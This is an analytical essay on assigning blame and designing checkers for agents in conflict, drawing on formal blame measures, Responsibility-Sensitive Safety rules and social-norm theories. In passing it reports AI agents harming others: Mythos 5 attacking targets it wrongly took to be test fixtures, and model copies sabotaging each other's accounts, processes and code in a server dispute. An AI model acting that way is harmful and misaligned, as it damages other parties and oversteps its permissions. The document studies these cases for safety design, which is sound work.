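Ferzan's main example comes from a 1999 court opinion in Washington State. Hundreds of mourners attend the funeral of an African-American civil rights leader. A white supremacist turns up and shouts racial insults, but threatens no one. The enraged mourners rush at him, and he pulls out a concealed gun and kills several of them. The mourners were wrong to attack, but it is hard to accept that he was entitled to shoot them. Ferzan concludes that both sides did wrong. The man forfeited his right to self-defence by starting the fight, but this does not justify the attack on him.

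A checker should therefore count both initiation and provocation against an actor, but treat only initiation as clearing the other side. A program that looks for a single guilty party will misjudge cases like the funeral.

Ferzan limits the forfeiture to people who knowingly risk bringing force on themselves without justification or excuse. Someone who uses a slur without knowing what it means can still defend himself. So A would not count as a provocateur if it built its shield without realising how suspicious B was.

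However, awareness alone cannot be enough for blame. Suppose a bully has told a woman that he will shoot her if she leaves her house. She knows the risk, but she is still entitled to go out and to defend herself if he attacks. Otherwise the most violent people would decide what everyone else was free to do, and they would have a reason to make more threats.

An innocent activity can also become unjustified because of its purpose. In the film *Death Wish*, the hero walks around looking like an easy victim so that muggers will attack him and he can kill them. Ferzan argues that he is not justified, because he is taking over the state's job of dealing with criminals. But she calls the general question of when a provocateur's conduct is justified "incredibly complex" and does not offer a complete test.

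The demand example shows why that missing test is needed. When A demands 75 units, it knows there is a 0.4 chance of a fight, so it meets the awareness condition. Whether the risk was unjustified depends on what A was entitled to ask for. B looks like the bully for fighting if 75 of the units already belonged to A, but A looks like the provocateur if half of them belonged to B. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a checker cannot tell from them whether the risk was justified.

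### One kind of forfeiture or two?

Ferzan's view involves two kinds of forfeiture, one for aggressors and one for provocateurs, and they are hard to reconcile. An aggressor who throws a punch may still defend himself if the victim tries to kill him, because killing is out of proportion to a punch. For provocateurs, Ferzan limits the forfeiture to what they foresaw. A man who insults someone, knowing that the other may kill him for it, therefore loses the right to resist being killed. He would have kept more protection by throwing a punch, even though a punch is usually a worse wrong than an insult.

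Under the foresight limit, people also keep more of their defensive rights if they underestimate the reaction they will provoke. Someone who delivers a vicious insult and expects only a shove keeps most of these rights, while someone who delivers a mild insult and expects a knife attack loses them.

A rival account has a single rule, that people lose defensive rights in proportion to their responsibility for an unjust threat. An aggressor poses the threat directly, and a provocateur contributes to it by making someone else more likely to pose it. Under this rule, the man at the funeral could defend himself, but not with deadly force. The mourners would still have been wrong to attack him, because hurting him did not protect them.

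This seems the better rule, since it never leaves a provocateur worse off than an aggressor merely because he predicted the response correctly. But it requires a way to measure contributions, perhaps by how much the provocateur changed the other person's disposition. If a taunt raises the chance of violence from 10% to 30%, the provocateur would be responsible for those 20 percentage points, and the person who then chose violence would be responsible for the rest.

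### A formula for blame

A similar difference between probabilities is at the centre of a formal definition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed. Let $\varphi$ be a bad outcome, $a$ the action the actor took and $a'$ something it could have done instead. The first ingredient is how much more likely $a$ made the outcome:

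$$\delta = \max(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \mid a) - \Pr(\varphi \mid a'))$$

Here $\Pr(\varphi \mid a)$ means the probability of the outcome if the actor does $a$. The definition then discounts this number if the alternative would have cost the actor more:

$$\text{blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\ 0)}{N}$$

The costs of the two actions are $c(a)$ and $c(a')$, and $N$, which is larger than any of the costs, determines how much costs matter. When there are several alternatives, the highest score counts. The discount covers cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so few people would blame him, even though his inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1.

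In the demand example, take $N = 100$ and let the cost of an alternative be the expected payoff that the actor would give up by choosing it. A's demand of 75 raises the probability of a fight from 0 to 0.4. Demanding 55 would have reduced A's expected payoff from 61 to 55, a cost of 6. A's degree of blame is

$$0.4 \times \frac{100 - 6}{100} = 0.376$$

A low-cost B that fights makes the fight certain, when accepting would have prevented it. Accepting would have given B 25 instead of 40, a cost of 15, so B's degree of blame is

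$$1 \times \frac{100 - 15}{100} = 0.85$$

A's score uses only the probabilities before A sends the message, so it does not depend on which B receives the demand. A checker could therefore calculate the score in advance.

The same calculation applies to the missile shield. If A reasonably believes that B trusts it, building the shield does not raise the chance of an attack, and A's score is zero. If A realises that a low-cost B would attack and a high-cost B would not, $\delta$ is 0.4. A's final score is then below 0.4 only to the extent that A would suffer without the shield.

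A's blame score of 0.376 and B's of 0.85 each compare one actor's choice with that actor's alternative, taking the other's behaviour as given. Either actor could have prevented the fight alone, so both can score highly. The scores add up to 1.226 because they are not shares of a single total. Similarly, a criminal court can hold two people fully responsible for one crime. The two scores also rest on different information, since A was unsure about B's cost and B was not.

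An older measure from Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, works similarly. An actor's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the actor's choice decisive. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the fight between A and B, each choice was already decisive, so each side has a responsibility of 1.

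Even the ranking of A and B depends on a judgement about $N$, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect to vary with the situation. With $N = 20$, A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.25, and A is more blameworthy for any value of $N$ below 21. Somebody has to decide how much sacrifice to expect of an actor for the sake of peace and choose $N$ accordingly, because the formula does not determine it.

A more serious limitation is that the formula does not account for anyone's rights. Suppose A tells B to hand over 75 units or be attacked. A low-cost B that refuses still scores 0.85, the same as if A had asked without a threat. A mugging victim who resists would also score highly, unless the wallet was worth a great deal. Distinguishing aggressors from provocateurs would require an additional rule, such as one that cancels the score of anyone resisting an attack or a threat.

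Under this definition, someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though they aimed to save the five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore define intention separately. Roughly, an actor intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. A does not intend a fight in this sense, because it would demand 75 even if the demand did not affect the chance of a fight. The hero of *Death Wish* does intend a fight, because he would have no reason to take his walks if they could not attract muggers.

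### Nearly blameless one by one

The formula gives odd results when many actors contribute to the same harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die out. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out.

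Each fisherman's score is close to zero, because he was almost sure that the fish would die whatever he did. Nor can anyone call his belief unreasonable, since it turned out to be true. But the fishermen together clearly caused the loss. (Chockler and Halpern's measure also gives a small number. Ninety others would have had to stop before one man's choice mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/91.)

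The same flaw would largely excuse pre-emptive attacks. If A is 95% sure that B will start a war anyway, attacking first raises the probability of war by at most 0.05, so A's degree of blame for the war is tiny. If B reasons the same way, war breaks out and neither side is much to blame for it. A developer could avoid this by scoring each side for its own attack instead of for the war, but that would mean going back to a list of hostile acts.

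Friedenberg and Halpern first score the group's blameworthiness. The score is based on how much less likely the outcome would have been if the members had coordinated, and it is reduced according to how hard it would have been to coordinate. The group is very blameworthy if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, but hardly blameworthy if no two of them speak the same language. The score depends on whether coordination was feasible, not on whether the fishermen wanted it. Fearon's two gunslingers would get a low score because, without a sheriff, they have no easy way to enforce a truce.

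The next step is to divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, and note how much the group's blame rises when each one arrives. The Shapley value is each member's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival. It is the only division that meets three conditions:

- The members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
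- Renaming the members changes nothing.
- If a member adds at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, that member's share is at least as large.

The method gives A and B real shares of the blame. The table assumes that coordinating has no cost of its own and again uses $N = 100$. The first three columns give the blame of each possible group, and the last two give A's and B's shares.

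| | A alone | B alone | A and B together | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using A's beliefs before the demand | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Knowing that B's cost is low | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.575 | 0.425 |

In the top row, A and B share the blame equally for a 0.4 chance of a fight. A could remove that chance by demanding 55, which would lower its expected payoff by 6. B could also remove it by always accepting, which from A's point of view would lower B's payoff by 6 on average. Avoiding a fight would raise their combined payoff from 92 to 100.

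In the bottom row, the fight is certain once A demands 75. A would have received 55 instead of 40 by demanding 55, so its score has no discount. B would still have given up 15 by accepting. A now gets more than half of the blame, although neither side did anything different.

Not everyone accepts that blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher Cooper, who compared a group to a stew. The flavour comes from the way the ingredients combine, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the carrots. Similarly, a group may be to blame for some wrongs without each member having a particular share of the blame. Courts also sometimes avoid dividing responsibility by letting an injured person recover full damages from any one of several defendants. Friedenberg and Halpern suspect that courts do this for reasons other than blame, such as the risk that one defendant cannot pay.

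### What a blame checker has to be told

A's blame score depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. If A is overconfident and puts the probability of a high-cost B at 0.9, its score for demanding 75 drops from 0.376 to about 0.08. An actor could therefore avoid blame by being careless about the facts. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the beliefs the person should have had in such cases, as with a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident is unlikely, or a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings.

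Ferzan would not go that far, because she requires actual awareness of the risk. The disagreement matters for AI agents. A checker that relied on the model's own beliefs would tend to excuse Mythos 5's attacks in the simulations that followed the UK AISI incident, because the model often believed without good reason that its targets were part of the test. Using the beliefs a careful agent would have had seems safer, and it does not require finding out what the model really believes. But someone must then decide what a careful agent would have concluded from the same evidence.

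Friedenberg and Halpern use the example of a seven-member committee to show how much a person's beliefs affect her degree of blame. The committee needs four votes to pass a bill. All the members would like it to pass, but some may benefit from voting no, and five vote no, so the bill fails. One of the five thought each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and her degree of blame is 0.073. Another had as much to lose but put the chance at 40%. Her blame is 0.125 because she had more reason to think that action was needed. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022 because she could have put pressure on the others.

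It is hard to estimate how difficult coordination would have been when nobody tried to reach an agreement, but experiments can help. Copies of Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce in Anthropic's server dispute, so coordination was clearly feasible for that model in that setting. The older models usually did not reach one, and a checker would have to decide whether they could have, because only inability would excuse them.

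Friedenberg and Halpern assume that each actor acts once, but real disputes are sequences of actions. For example, one agent disables another's account, the second kills the first one's processes, and the first then plants malicious code. The code looks like retaliation if the record starts at the killed processes, but like continued aggression if it starts a few minutes earlier, when the account was disabled.

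Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that the framework can, in principle, handle this by treating an actor's whole strategy as one action. But a checker has to assess the next message, not a complete plan. There are also very many possible plans. An agent that chooses between two options on each of ten turns can produce 1,024 different sequences, and far more plans are possible when its choices can depend on what the others do. In the law of damages, two scholars have already used the Shapley value to divide the costs of accidents in which each person's harm depends on what earlier people did. But a court divides the costs afterwards, when it already knows the sequence.

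Computing time is a problem even with single actions. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) calculated Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score automatically, using models learned from data. They tested the method on lung cancer staging, teamwork management and trolley problems, and compared the results with human judgements. In the worst case, computing time grows exponentially with the number of variables, though the method can save time by skipping situations with zero probability.

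*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower measure for robots and vehicles that share space with people. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, the program works out which of the pedestrian's possible movements would still avoid a collision and compares them with those that would have been available if the robot had behaved as expected. If the robot removed half of those movements, its score is 0.5.

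This measure is much easier to calculate than blame under a general theory, but it would miss most provocation. An insult does not take away any of the listener's options, so it would score zero. The measure also needs a baseline, the "expected" action, which a designer might take from traffic rules that specify who is at fault in a collision.

### Direct and distant causes in Claude's constitution

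A developer can also describe the relevant considerations in words and leave the model to weigh them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does this for harm in general. It treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through a third party's free actions. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to a student who then breaks into one, even if both acted wrongly in some sense.

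The constitution also lists factors that affect how much weight Claude should give to a possible harm. They include the harm's probability and severity, the difference Claude's action makes, and whether Claude is the proximate (immediate) cause, though the text adds that being a distant cause is not good either. Another factor is how responsible Claude is, which may be less if someone deceived it into causing the harm.

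Several of these factors correspond to parts of the formal definitions. Probability and the difference made are the ingredients of $\delta$, and a deceived agent has excusably false beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does not distinguish direct from distant causes. If the costs were equal, it would give A the same score for causing a 0.4 chance of a fight by its own attack or through B's response. Under Anthropic's general rule, a demand that leads B to attack would usually count as less serious than an attack by A that did the same damage.

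## Rules of conduct that prevent clashes if everyone follows them

Drivers on a busy road know little about one another's beliefs or plans, yet most trips end without a collision because each driver can count on the others to follow the rules. A checker can likewise pass an action if it follows rules that prevent clashes when everyone follows them. The checker then doesn't need to predict how others will respond or work out what the actor believed. But someone has to find such rules, and the other actors have to follow them.

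### A rulebook for self-driving cars

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who all worked at the driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of duties called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that nothing can guarantee a car on the road will never be in an accident. On a multi-lane highway, for example, the surrounding cars can close in and leave it no way to escape, and the only sure way to avoid this is to keep the car off the road.

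They also doubt that test driving can show a car to be safe enough. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean repeating the test. A simulator would have to reproduce how people react to any odd moves the new software makes, and verifying that it does so is just as hard.

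RSS therefore has a more modest aim: a car should never cause an accident, and it should make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. This is an interpretation of the duty of care in law, and it rests on five rules:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on the right of way. A green light does not entitle a driver to hit a car that is stuck in the junction.
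- Take care where the view is limited.
- Avoid an accident whenever this is possible without causing another.

The first rule shows how the model turns such phrases into numbers. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. The gap is safe if the rear car could stop in time even in the worst case that the model allows. In that case, the front car brakes at the maximum rate $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The rear car speeds up at the rate $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ for its whole reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at only the minimum required rate, $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. If the rear car's speed is $v_r$ and the front car's is $v_f$, the smallest safe gap is

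$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

or zero if this number is negative. For example, let both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 and at most 8 m/s²:

- While reacting, the rear car covers 20 metres at its present speed and 1 more because it accelerates.
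- It is then travelling at 22 metres per second and needs $22^2/8 = 60.5$ metres to stop.
- The front car needs $20^2/16 = 25$ metres to stop.

The safe gap is therefore $20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5$ metres.

When the gap is smaller than this, the situation is *dangerous*, and both cars must make a *proper response*. The rear car has one second to react and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s². Similar rules cover sideways movement, and on a road with several lanes the situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. A car is *responsible* for an accident if it did not respond properly.

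A monitor can check all of this from positions, speeds and accelerations. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that each rule pairs a condition on the present with a response that keeps the car safe from then on. The car can therefore tell whether it can stay safe by checking whether the condition holds now.

### What the proof covers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every road user follows the rules. A collision can happen only after the situation has become dangerous, and at that point the gap is still large enough for the proper responses to end the danger or stop the rear car. The same reasoning applies to each later dangerous situation in the trip.

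Each car works out its duties towards every other car separately and follows the strictest of them. This keeps the calculation short, but it works only if the duties never contradict one another. If the car in front also had to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at once.

The proof does not protect a compliant car from drivers who break the rules. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres, and a gap of 56.5 metres is 5 metres too short for a rear car that does only the minimum the rules require. The model could allow for harder braking, but if it assumed that the front car might stop instantly, the safe gap would be 81.5 metres and traffic could not flow normally. Quicker reactions would reduce the original 56.5-metre gap, to about 34 metres with a reaction time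 of 0.3 seconds, which Hasuo gives as an example.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these numbers, because the numbers determine what each driver may assume about the others. Hasuo reports that people often advocated RSS in efforts to write safety standards, notably IEEE 2846. The engineering association IEEE published that standard in 2022, and the standard's title refers to the "assumptions" in safety models for automated driving.

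Hasuo also warns that each proof covers one type of road situation and that the number of situations is huge. He suggests using whatever rules exist as a safety layer. Complex software drives the car until a monitor detects that a safety condition is about to fail, and then a simpler controller takes over and carries out the proper response.

### An accident without a clear culprit

When cars collide, at least one of them has broken a rule, provided that everyone could see everyone else. This is not always true if something blocks a driver's view. Suppose a yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance, and the red car hides a blue car that has stopped further ahead. The red car swerves around the blue car at the last moment. The yellow car cannot swerve because there is another car beside it, so it hits the blue car.

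The yellow car complied with RSS, which lets it assume that the red car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front. Without this assumption, a car travelling at 30 metres per second and able to brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 metres behind the next car, and highway drivers often keep much less. The red car broke the rules but was not in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can blame it. (A measure of moral blame based on probabilities could count the red car, since braking earlier would have made the crash less likely.)

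This case is consistent with the proof, because the red car did not comply. It shows that rules can prevent every accident when everyone follows them and still fail to identify a culprit when someone doesn't. In *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, Shi and Naumov (2026) call a law useful if it prevents the bad outcome whenever everyone obeys, and gap-free if at least one agent is responsible whenever the bad outcome occurs. They prove that finding the least restrictive law of either kind is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. This holds even if all agents act only once, at the same time, though there are efficient ways to find approximate answers.

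Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, found another gap when they translated some of the RSS rules into deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions. A car's duties concern only collisions between itself and one other car, so RSS permits it to help cause an accident between two others. For example, a driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind brake too, until a third car hits that second one. A defender of RSS could answer that the third driver should have kept a safe distance, but an AI agent could use the same excuse after setting two rivals against each other.

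Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's translation of the right-of-way rule also shows a limit of checking actors one at a time. If the rule only forbids cars to take the right of way, they can all comply by waiting forever. The cars also have to let someone through, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas treat as an obligation of the whole group. A checker that watches a single car can't tell from that car's waiting whether the group has met this obligation.

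### Learning how drivers share the work

A developer can try to learn who must give way from traffic data instead of writing the rule by hand. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, trained a model on driving data from Boston. For any pair of cars, the model gives each driver a number, which is zero if both must do equal work to avoid a collision and positive if that driver must do more. It learned to give higher numbers to the driver behind and to a driver who has stopped at a junction while another car is crossing.

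They then tested three controllers in 120 simulated drives of ten seconds each. The controller that used the learned shares had safety violations 0.83% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one that always split the task equally. A controller that prepared for the worst possible behaviour from others was as safe as the learned one, but it covered less distance and was off the road almost three times as much. The two percentages probably represent one violation and three, so the safety advantage over an equal split is uncertain.

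Cosner and colleagues also used the model to analyse two crashes. In one, a car turns onto a road in front of another car, which keeps accelerating. The turning driver has the larger share of responsibility at first, but the accelerating driver commits the larger violations just before the crash. The researchers conclude that the accelerating driver is ultimately to blame, but admit that this reading is subjective.

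It is also hard to tell from the data whether a driver slowed down out of duty or wanted to go slower anyway. If most drivers in a city follow the car ahead too closely, a model trained on their behaviour may learn that drivers have no duty to leave more space.

### Social laws for artificial agents

Computer scientists proposed similar rules for robots long before RSS. Around 1990, Moses, Shoham and Tennenholtz developed the idea of a *social law*, a set of restrictions that a designer places on agents so that each can make its own plans without getting in the others' way. The restrictions have to leave every agent enough freedom to do its job.

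Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, calls a law useful if it leaves every agent at least one strategy that guarantees a chosen minimum payoff, as long as the others obey. He uses "convention" narrowly, to mean a law that leaves each agent exactly one strategy, such as keeping to the right of the road. Other laws forbid some actions and let agents choose among the rest.

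Earlier work assumed that agents would obey, which is reasonable if one designer builds them all. If they have different designers, each agent needs a reason to obey. Tennenholtz assumes that agents judge each strategy by its worst possible result. He calls a law *stable* if, roughly, no agent can improve its guaranteed payoff by breaking the law while the others obey it.

Surprisingly, a law that leaves agents some choice can be stable when no convention is. The payoffs below are made up, but they have the same structure as an example of Tennenholtz's, in which two agents choose among four options. The table gives agent 2's payoff:

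| Agent 2's choice | If agent 1 chooses A | If agent 1 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 |

If a convention requires agent 1 to choose A, agent 2 can safely switch to D and get a payoff of 2. If it requires agent 1 to choose B, agent 2 can switch to C. But if the law only forbids C and D, agent 2 does not know whether agent 1 will choose A or B. Either C or D might then get it nothing, so a cautious agent obeys and takes its guaranteed 1.

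The result depends on that caution. If D gave agent 2 a payoff of 3 against A, and agent 2 thought A and B equally likely, its expected payoff from D would be 1.5. An agent that maximises its expected payoff would then break the law.

The same problem arises in the demand example. Suppose a law forbids A to demand 75 and requires B to accept a demand of 55. If A demands 75 anyway, it may end up in a fight worth 40, so a cautious A obeys and takes 55. But an A that maximises its expected payoff breaks the law, because demanding 75 is worth 61 on average. The law also has to leave B free to fight an unlawful demand, because if B had to accept every demand, even a cautious A would demand 75.

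Some games have no stable law. Tennenholtz gives an example in which one agent wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, so whatever the law prescribes, one of them would rather do something else. Even when a stable law exists, finding it can take a long time, because the problem is NP-complete and no known method solves every large case quickly. Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, prove the same about designing laws that permit an action only under certain conditions, including conditions about what groups of agents could bring about.

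### Checking a law by searching for a failure

A designer who already has a law in mind can ask whether it is *robust*, meaning that every agent is certain to reach its goal by following any plan that would work if it were acting alone. *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (Tuisov, Mishlyakov and colleagues, 2025) turns this question into a problem for an ordinary planning program, which normally searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. Here, the program searches for a series of actions in which an agent follows such a plan and fails.

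They illustrate the method with two robots on a grid of three rows and two columns. The red robot starts in the top right corner and wants to reach the middle cell on the left. The blue robot starts in the bottom left corner and wants to reach the middle cell on the right. The program tests three sets of rules:

- With no law, blue may reach its goal first, and red then drives into it on the way to its own.
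- If robots must wait for a cell to clear before entering it, red does not hit blue but waits forever.
- If robots must also move only anticlockwise, red travels along the top and blue along the bottom, and the program finds no failure.

The program keeps one shared copy of the world and a private copy for each robot. In the shared copy, it tries different plans and orders of moves, looking for a forbidden move, a deadlock or a missed goal. In the private copies, it checks that each robot's moves belong to a plan that would have worked if the other had stayed still. Without this check, the program could produce a failure by making a robot behave senselessly. Tuisov and colleagues prove that a solution to the search exists exactly when the law is not robust, so if the program searches every possibility and finds none, the law is robust.

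That exhaustive search is the hard part. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, the program found failures in 20 grid problems without a law, but could confirm that a law was robust in only 6. A search that runs out of time does not show whether the law is robust.

Some tasks may have no robust law to confirm. In one set of delivery problems, drivers without a truck depend on others to return one, so they cannot plan independently. In a set of block-stacking problems, one robot arm has the goal of putting block A on block B, while a second has the goal of putting B on block C. Each arm could reach its goal alone, but they have to build a single tower together, and the researchers know of no law that ensures they will.

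Robustness also covers only plans that obey the law. If the blue robot drives clockwise, red loses its guarantee.

### Where nobody has agreed on the rules

Cars and grid robots have few possible moves, and a regulator or designer can set their duties. AI agents that negotiate or share computers with strangers often have neither advantage.

One part of RSS could still carry over, which is to assume the worst the other driver may reasonably do instead of predicting what that driver will do. If a rule allowed A to assume that B's losses from fighting are at least 10 units, any demand below 60 would count as safe, and a checker could enforce that limit without knowing B's actual losses. The rule would fail if those losses were only 2 units, since B would then fight rather than accept a demand of 55. B could not be blamed for this in the way a driver who brakes too hard can be, because B never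 agreed to the assumption and does nothing wrong by having low losses. There is also no obvious way to choose the minimum, because nothing limits how little an opponent loses by fighting in the way that tyres and brakes limit how quickly a car can stop.

The list of permitted actions is harder to carry over. RSS can define a reckless cut-in because driving consists of speeding up, slowing down and steering. An agent that writes messages can make the same threat in countless ways, and nobody has a formula for when a message becomes provocative.

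Rule-breakers can also take advantage of agents that comply. Under RSS, a car must make way for a reckless driver if this prevents a crash, so aggressive drivers may learn to cut in front of self-driving cars. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2's opponents similarly learned that they could safely escalate. The police and courts can punish a reckless driver afterwards, but the threat of punishment is less of a deterrent to an agent that can abandon its account and open another.

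If one company runs the platform, it can enforce some rules without anyone's agreement by making the forbidden actions impossible. In Anthropic's server experiment, the operator could have prevented much of the sabotage by denying each copy of the model the permissions to disable the others' accounts and kill their processes. But no law could have been robust in that experiment, because the copies could not all fulfil their instructions. The operator would still have had to change the instructions or decide which copy should succeed.

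## Judging an action by whether it is customary and appropriate

People who share a queue, a meeting or a comment thread rarely have a rulebook like the one for self-driving cars, but most of them know what the others expect. A checker could use the same kind of knowledge. It would approve an action that fits what the community expects of someone in that role, instead of predicting what the action will lead to.

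If A and B in the demand example belong to a community in which parties with equal claims split things evenly, the checker can reject the demand for 75 units without knowing B's costs or the chance of a fight. The custom also provides a standard for what each side was entitled to ask for, which the test of blame lacked.

### Lewis on convention

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential account of convention in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. For example, two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's, and don't care which. If they have always met at Luigi's, each has a reason to go there again.

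For Lewis, a regular way of acting in a recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold and are common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on:

- Everyone conforms.
- Everyone expects the others to conform.
- Everyone has about the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
- Everyone wants full conformity, provided that at most one person would otherwise deviate.
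- Some incompatible alternative would have served too, because everyone would want full conformity to that one if nearly everybody followed it.

The last condition makes conventions arbitrary. Driving on the left, for example, works as well as driving on the right. Lewis also argued that conventions tend to become norms. Someone who breaks one acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, so others tend to reproach, distrust or punish them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could follow a convention without thinking anyone ought to.

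A and B have different preferences, so Lewis's definition does not cover their dispute. But the economist Robert Sugden argued that customs can also settle disputes over property. Suppose two people each value an item at 2 units. If neither fights, they share it, and if only one fights, that person takes it all. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the item but loses 2 units in the fight, so each has an expected payoff of −1. The rule "fight for what you already hold, and otherwise give way" is then an equilibrium, because a person without the item gets 0 by giving way and −1 by fighting.

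This custom prevents fights only while fighting does enough harm. If a fight did each person just half a unit of harm, the one without the item would expect a net gain of 0.5 from fighting and would stop giving way.

### The theory of appropriateness

A group based mostly at Google DeepMind has developed a broader account. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that people mostly decide what to do by completing familiar patterns, much as a language model predicts the next words. In effect, a person answers three questions, which the theory takes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen:

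- What kind of situation am I in?
- What kind of person am I?
- What does someone like me do in a situation like this?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, contrast these with the questions a rational calculator would ask: what are my options, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value? In their view, weighing consequences is itself sometimes appropriate, because people learn that some situations call for calculation.

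In this theory, a sanction is any sign of approval or disapproval, from a frown to a prison sentence. A behaviour is normative when a widely shared pattern of sanctions encourages it. Let $p(a \mid o, m)$ be the probability that a person with memories $m$ takes action $a$ in situation $o$. Now change the memories to $m'$, in which somebody disapproved of that action at least once. The person is sensitive to the sanction if

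$$p(a \mid o, m') < p(a \mid o, m)$$

This person need not have been the target of the disapproval and may know of it only through gossip. People therefore learn from sanctions against others as well as against themselves.

What is appropriate depends on the setting, the role and the culture. In an example from the philosopher Peter Railton, an airline strands a professor overnight in Dallas. She calls an old college friend, who invites her to stay. In the morning she helps herself to food from the fridge but never considers reading her friend's diaries. Had she been stuck in Tokyo, she would have been much slower to call a former exchange student she knew there, because she would not know whether he would find the call rude or be offended if she didn't call.

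### Why custom could be easier to compute

The professor can leave the diaries alone without imagining her friend's reaction. Leibo and colleagues point out that a person can remember a norm without modelling any of the individuals present, because the norm applies to everyone in the community. Simulating possible futures takes effort, and they think people do it rarely. A checker that relies on norms also avoids a search that grows with every round of responses.

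Norms also leave public evidence, whereas what B would lose by fighting is hidden. People repeat their customs, complain about breaches and write some of the rules down, and language models have been trained on much of the resulting text. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about how to make a cleaning robot throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Today a developer can tell a language model to act as a human janitor would.

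Customs may also contain lessons about keeping the peace that nobody can put into words. Many customs, such as taking turns or avoiding politics among people likely to disagree, do reduce friction. A community can keep a useful practice without understanding it, as when a religious rule about food happens to protect people from disease. But Leibo and colleagues also hold that much of what norms require is arbitrary and that some norms do harm, so a custom's survival is weak evidence that it prevents conflict.

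### An email to a rival's customers

Wray, Jones and Laird (2023), in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, divide compliance with norms into five tasks. An agent has to put a rule into terms it can use, recognise when the rule is relevant, match it to the people and objects in the situation, choose an action, and deal with any clash between rules. A checker that reviews a proposed action can use a shorter version of this list.

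As an illustration, consider a software firm's sales agent that wants to email a discount offer to 400 customers of a rival firm:

1. **Identify the community and role.** The agent is writing as a supplier to business customers in its own trade.
2. **Retrieve the norm.** In many trades, firms may approach each other's customers, as long as they say who they are, obtain the addresses openly and make only claims they can support.
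3. **Compare the action.** An email that names the sender and goes to published addresses passes. It fails if the addresses come from a file that a former employee of the rival took, or if the email falsely hints that the rival is going bankrupt.

The checker is easy to run because it doesn't predict whether the rival will respond with a lawsuit or a price war. But a desperate rival might retaliate even against an ordinary offer, and the checker would miss this.

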